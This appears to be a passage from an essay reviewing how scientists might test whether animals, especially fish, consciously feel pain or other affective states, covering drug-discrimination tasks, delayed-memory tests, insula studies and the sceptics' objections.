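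It is harder to find out what the rat is detecting. According to *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder*, drugs that rats treat as alike tend to act on cells in similar ways. For instance, the better a drug blocks one kind of serotonin receptor, the better it stops rats from recognising LSD. The rats may therefore be tracking a chemical effect that need not feel like anything. That explanation works less well for the rats' response to the cat, which involved no drug. But PTZ and a cat might both make a rat's heart race, and the rat could press the lever because its heart is racing, without feeling afraid. Even in people, the ability to tell drugs apart doesn't exactly match what they report feeling.

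In *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior* (2025), researchers trained rats for 44 days to choose between levers based on either a drug state or a visual signal. Using an internal state was associated with activity in the anterior insula. In people, this region connects signals from inside the body with emotion, so the result makes it more plausible that rats and people judge their own states in similar ways. It doesn't show that the rats' states felt good or bad, because the activity could also reflect a neutral bodily change.

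Evidence that an animal is conscious of its bodily state does not show that the state feels good or bad to it. A rat may be conscious of its heartbeat, or of being dizzy, without minding either. *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes* (2025) notes that a fish's heart rate can rise because it expects a reward or because it fears a punishment. To test affect, experimenters should therefore compare an unpleasant state with a pleasant one that is equally arousing. They could train an animal to press a particular lever when given a drug that causes anxiety, then test it with a predator and with a signal that a favourite food is coming. If it pressed that lever only for the predator, arousal could not explain the choice.

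An even better test would use several unpleasant states that have little in common physically, such as hunger, cold and nausea. Suppose a fish learned to bump one target for some of these states and another for pleasant ones. If it then chose correctly the first time it was in an unpleasant state it hadn't been trained on, it would have to be using something close to valence. The fish might not feel that signal of value, but it could use it for memory, comparison and arbitrary actions, which we can't say of the liking that made thirsty students drink more without feeling better.

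### Remembering across a delay

Blindsight patients can reach for an object they say they can't see, using a suitable grip, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it is presented. The same delay stops them from reaching around an obstacle in the blind part of their visual field. Similarly, people who have lost conscious touch can respond correctly to a touch as it happens, but not a moment later.

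Evidence from tasks with a delay suggests that holding information in working memory, the short-term store we use to keep a phone number in mind, may require awareness. This evidence is not conclusive, because the visual pathways that guide immediate movements may keep no record of what they process, whether or not their signals are conscious. Researchers still disagree about how much working memory depends on awareness.

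*Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026) reports a search for something like blindsight in mice. The mice ran through a virtual scene towards targets. When a target appeared on the left or right as well as in the centre, running to the one at the side earned a reward. When the only target was central, running to it earned the reward, so going to the centre indicated that a mouse had detected nothing at the sides. After losing the visual cortex on one side of the brain, the mice behaved as if blind on the opposite side. The researchers also found that what they call putatively conscious vision depends on the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory.

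Working-memory tasks normally use stimuli with little emotional importance, such as neutral images. Even if research on people showed that such a task required awareness, passing it would be no better evidence that a fish feels pain than passing the mirror test, because a fish can remember where a dot was without the dot feeling good or bad to it.

For the task to test affect, the animal would have to remember how bad something was. Researchers might apply a mild or a strong pulse of heat to a fish, wait several seconds, and reward it for choosing one target after the mild pulse and another after the strong one. But the fish could be remembering the pulse's intensity. Morphine reduces the unpleasantness of pain in people more than its intensity, so researchers could test whether it made the fish classify strong pulses as mild. This would be only a rough check, because morphine also weakens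 reflexes in rats whose spinal cords are cut off from their brains, so it doesn't act on unpleasantness alone.

Mason and Lavery suggest a test that uses memory for whole events. It builds on an experiment in which rats encountered four smells, one after another, in different places. The experimenters then offered the rats a choice between two smells, two places, or two combinations of smell and place, and rewarded them for choosing the one that had come first. The rats succeeded, so they must have remembered the order of events in a series they had been through only once. But the experiment tested memory for smells, places and order, none of which has to feel good or bad.

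In Mason and Lavery's version, the animal would encounter each smell or place in a different affective state, for example while hungry, under threat or receiving rewarding brain stimulation. The experimenters would then ask which of two places it had visited in a worse state.

The experimenters would have to reward some animals for choosing the place where they had felt worse, and others for choosing the place where they had felt better. Observing which place an animal avoids would not be enough, because much simpler learning can make a place attractive or repellent. Even a protozoan can learn to avoid bright places where it has received shocks. The animals should also have to compare states with different causes, such as hunger and fear, because otherwise they might remember an empty stomach and not how it felt. An animal that succeeded would have remembered the value of a past state and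 used it to choose a place. As with the lever tests, someone could still argue that the animal never felt that value, but the test would at least involve the right component.

### Faces, insulas and optimism

All these tests compare an animal's behaviour with what people can do while unaware. Paul and colleagues also discuss using evidence about the brain to choose between behavioural signs. In people, the front of the insula seems to contribute to how unpleasant pain is. When researchers damaged a similar area in mice, the mice grimaced less in response to pain but contracted their abdomens as much as before. The researchers speculated that grimacing might be a sign of felt pain and contraction a sign of nociception. This interpretation assumes that the insula does the same job in mice as in people, and a sceptic would want evidence for that. The brain evidence is still a better clue than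 pain behaviour alone, because it gives a reason to prefer one response to another.

Some human evidence separates emotional reactions from feelings more directly. Epileptic seizures that involve the amygdala, the anterior cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex often make people feel afraid, while comparable seizures confined to the amygdala do not. The anterior cingulate cortex may therefore be necessary for some conscious emotion. This evidence is less useful for fish, because researchers cannot confidently identify a counterpart to the anterior cingulate cortex in fish brains.

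Paul and colleagues are also cautious about tests of optimism and pessimism like those on bees. Many other species show optimistic or pessimistic biases, though some studies have found no effect or the opposite one. In people, the bias seems to involve conscious feelings, but an animal's nervous system might produce it without them.

### What the sceptics say about fish

Brian Key and Deborah Brown have proposed a more general approach than the argument from the missing cortex. They say scientists should work out which sequence of neural operations produces experience, then look for circuits in other species that could carry it out. This would avoid treating one mammalian structure as essential. But Mason and Lavery point out that even if we knew which features of a human brain are enough for experience, we would not know whether a brain with 90% of them has any experience.

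The exclusion method gives the sceptics a good deal of support on behaviour. Key and Brown say that it is difficult to tell whether a response reflects an experience of pain, and most of the responses fish researchers have relied on can occur in at least one of Mason and Lavery's four groups. The sceptics also have a point about some sharks and rays, which appear to lack nociceptors. If they do lack them, this is evidence against their feeling pain from injuries, but it has no bearing on bony fish such as trout, which have nociceptors.

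Ben Diggles and colleagues have repeatedly objected that researchers have not proved that fish or crustaceans feel pain. *A History of Pain Studies* responds that the researchers never claimed to have done so. In 2024, for example, Diggles and colleagues wrote that two reviews had concluded that crustaceans feel pain, when both had said that proof was impossible. The reply also argues that, since nobody can prove or disprove pain in these animals, we must accept some possibility of it. That is true, but the probability could be one in three or one in a million. The important question for both sides is how much each result should change that estimate.

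Sceptics Howard Browman and colleagues also argued in 2019 that stricter welfare rules for fish farming could make it harder to feed a growing population. This concern about food supply is relevant to what the rules should be, but not to whether fish feel pain. Browman and colleagues add that people can protect fish without deciding whether fish are sentient.

Researchers still disagree about whether fish feel pain. *Pain management in zebrafish*, a working group's report, says that many authors consider fish pain established beyond reasonable doubt. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a 2026 review, says that the evidence is growing and comes from several kinds of research, but its authors range from strong sceptics of fish pain to people who fully accept it.
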